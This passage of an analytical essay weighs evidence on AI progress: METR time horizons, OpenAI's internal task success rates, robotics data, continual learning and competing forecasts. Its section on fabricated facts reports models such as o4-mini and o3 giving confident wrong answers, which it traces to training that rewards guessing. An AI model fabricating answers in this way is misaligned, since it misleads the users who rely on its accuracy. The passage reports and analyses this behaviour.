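METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that a computer scores all of them, that none involves working with anyone else and that mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. He also thinks METR based its human completion times on too few people, and that those people were too unrepresentative. METR concedes much of the complaint about the tasks, and has found that models do worse on messier ones.

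OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, gives figures from its research staff's own work, which is not tidy in that way. It reports that the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose a great deal between March and October. The lower half of the table shows the results of applying the formula above to OpenAI's percentages, assuming that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

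| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this reading, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents got much better at completing long tasks some of the time without becoming dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolations from much longer tasks, so they could easily be wrong, and researchers probably gave the agents harder work as the agents improved. But Naam, who has looked at the data in more detail, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and he gets nine minutes for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

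Naam compares these figures with what the models' scores on general benchmarks would predict, and finds the predicted times 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some difference is to be expected, because METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times as fast. That could account for most of the gap between a work week on METR's tasks and two hours at OpenAI at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

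Results also differ widely from the averages depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially outside software, in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but from very different starting points.

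Work that calls for judgement is harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for the November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its index of general ability.

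This weakness in judgement could plausibly last because much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can test whether a program works by running it, but it can't easily tell whether a research direction was well chosen, which may take a year to become clear. If that is the obstacle, judgement is a limit of method. On tasks that a computer can check, the evidence suggests that the gap is one of scale, or at least that developers keep shrinking it with their present mix of larger models, more training and better software.

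How soon AI can do ordinary office work reliably depends on which trend progress follows. Closing Naam's 33-fold gap requires about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's pace or about eight years at the pace of the implied 80% horizon in the table.

### Fabricated facts

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can guess or decline to answer. OpenAI compared two of its smaller 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one correct answer.

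| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong ones. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini first. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention.

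These rates are much higher than a user would meet in everyday questions, because SimpleQA deliberately uses questions that an earlier model got wrong. The rates also date from 2025, and several generations of models have followed.

Greater ability alone evidently doesn't stop models from making things up. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 fabricated answers 33% of the time on a test of questions about public figures, twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false.

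Search helps a lot when the answer is on the web. GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and a version that could search got 90%. The remaining mistakes are harder to remove, because a web page can be wrong or the model can misread it. Search can't help with a question that no page answers.

Fabrication may persist for commercial reasons more than technical ones, because people like confident answers and a company whose model often answers "I don't know" may lose customers to one whose model doesn't. The evidence suggests that fabrication is a limit of one method, training that rewards guesses, which developers already know how to change. Some errors will always remain, as the theorems on fabrication imply, but the rate should keep falling wherever users demand accuracy. The difficult cases will be long reports with one invented detail among hundreds of true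 ones.

### Learning on the job

METR compares models with a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor on the first day. This is a fair comparison for a single task, but a contractor who did the same task six times would be much faster by the sixth. In METR's tests, the model makes six attempts with no memory of the earlier ones.

A language model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, normally stay fixed after its release. The model can use any information in its current session, including a long manual or its own earlier mistakes, but it loses that knowledge when the session ends unless other software saves it as notes and supplies them next time. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preference for American-style dates, but badly for skills such as editing, which nobody learns to do well from a list of past corrections, however complete.

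Models also need far more text than people do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also learn by looking and touching. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that about 10¹⁴ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years. That is about as much raw data as Llama 3's training text, though most of what a child sees is repetitive.

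Continuing to train a model on each day's work can damage what it already knows. The language models that learned eight card games, for instance, got worse at mathematics and programming. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tried to make such training more effective. Their model read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on what it had written. The researchers rewarded it for notes that later helped it answer questions without the passage. It got 47% of the questions right, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

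There is a reasonable case that this won't matter for long. A company can retrain its model every few months on the experience of millions of users, which no employee could acquire. Models can also read more background material at the start of a task than a person could absorb in a week. If these advantages bring a model close enough to an experienced colleague, how it learned won't matter.

However, retraining on everyone's experience teaches a model what many workplaces have in common. Much of what makes an experienced employee valuable is specific to one workplace, and often nobody has written it down. If weights stay fixed, a larger model will start the job knowing more than a smaller one, but it will learn no more from its first month. This is therefore the clearest limit of method among the four. The gap could still close suddenly, as it did in Go, if someone finds a way to update a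 model with little compute and without making it forget. A good test would be to give a model and a new employee the same job for three months and compare how much each improves.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

Sony's table tennis robot can beat professionals, but it works with one ball, one bat and a table of known size. A kitchen contains hundreds of objects, some of them soft, wet or transparent, and the objects vary from kitchen to kitchen.

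In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a robot model called π0.5 in homes it had not trained in. The robot tidied bedrooms and put away dishes, though it didn't always succeed at the first attempt. It did better the more homes it had trained in, and with about 100 it came close to a version that had trained in the test homes. We would expect this pattern from a gap of scale.

Longer chores were much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, programs had to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning entry earned only 26% of the available credit, even with partial marks and thousands of demonstrations to learn from.

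Robotics is severely short of training data. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 86,000 years to get through Llama 3's training text. Generalist AI, another American company, said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on robots and people handling objects, about 31 years' worth. An hour of handling isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but the difference is enormous. The text was available on the internet almost free, whereas someone has to record nearly every hour of manipulation.

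Data collection could get faster. Generalist AI said it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, and robots doing paid work would produce data along the way. Simulation can provide unlimited practice at tasks such as walking, where the physics is easy to imitate, but crumpled cloth and sticky jars are harder to simulate.

Reliability would remain a problem even with more data, because a robot's mistakes can break things. A robot that handles 40 dishes a day and drops one in 1,000 will break a dish every 25 days. Many households would put up with that, but they would be less tolerant of a similar failure rate when the robot was handling hot oil or working near a small child. Household robots may therefore spread as driverless cars did, from easy settings to difficult ones.

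The evidence mostly suggests that robots' limited dexterity is a problem of scale, and scaling up takes time and money. The gap could therefore last longer than one that a single new method would close. These results are from 2025, and this judgement would be wrong if a robot model could do ordinary chores dependably in hundreds of new homes.

### What the forecasters expect

LeCun thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence because predicting text teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves. He thinks progress requires systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. Robot models offer an early test of this. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 on a model that already connected pictures and language, so the robot model's success in new homes is some evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim.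 Its failures don't support the claim much, because they could equally come from a lack of data.

Marcus's objection is about reliability. He credits much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models, such as tools that run and check code, and doubts that larger models alone would have achieved it. The results at OpenAI support him on reliability. They have less bearing on whether progress will stop, since developers can keep adding tools.

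Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that useful AI agents were about a decade away. One reason was that a person can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. Another came from his years at Tesla, where he found that each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

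Anthropic expects much faster progress. It said in June 2026 that if the trend continues, models in 2027 might manage tasks that take a person weeks. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would pass 400 hours within a year.

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. By this they mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

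Their forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median in April for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, as the middle of 2028. Zvi, a blogger who follows the field closely, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 until this autumn. Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

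The main reason for the change was a METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. That implies that AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times (2^0.8). METR thought the overall speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

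This evidence is important but weaker than the change in the forecasts suggests. Anthropic removed most of the data that METR considered most useful, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate. In addition, the index of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, where models were already improving fastest. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano partly disagree and think higher spending on computing and other inputs explains much of it.

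| Forecaster | Result the view predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Systems that learn mainly from video overtake language-based ones at new physical tasks | A robot built on a language model does ordinary chores dependably in unfamiliar homes |
| Marcus | Horizons at 95% and 99% stay short, and most gains come from added tools | A model without such tools completes day-long tasks 95% of the time |
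| Karpathy | Agents still need close supervision around 2030 | Before then, an agent improves over months in a job as a new employee would |
| Naam | The 80% horizon on real work grows far more slowly than METR's | The 80% horizon at OpenAI or Google starts doubling every few months |
| Anthropic | Models complete tasks of several weeks in 2027 | Horizons stay near one work week |
| AI Futures authors | AI systems can replace a leading company's human researchers during 2027 | At the end of 2027, people still choose the research directions and rescue failed tasks |

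Marcus could be right about reliability and Anthropic about the length of tasks, because a model can succeed at longer tasks half the time without succeeding every time. Naam and AI Futures disagree more directly, and OpenAI's figures could help settle their disagreement fairly soon. If OpenAI's 80% horizon grows as fast as METR's, it will rise from 16 minutes to more than two and a half hours by October 2027, but at the pace of the past seven months it will reach only about 25 minutes.
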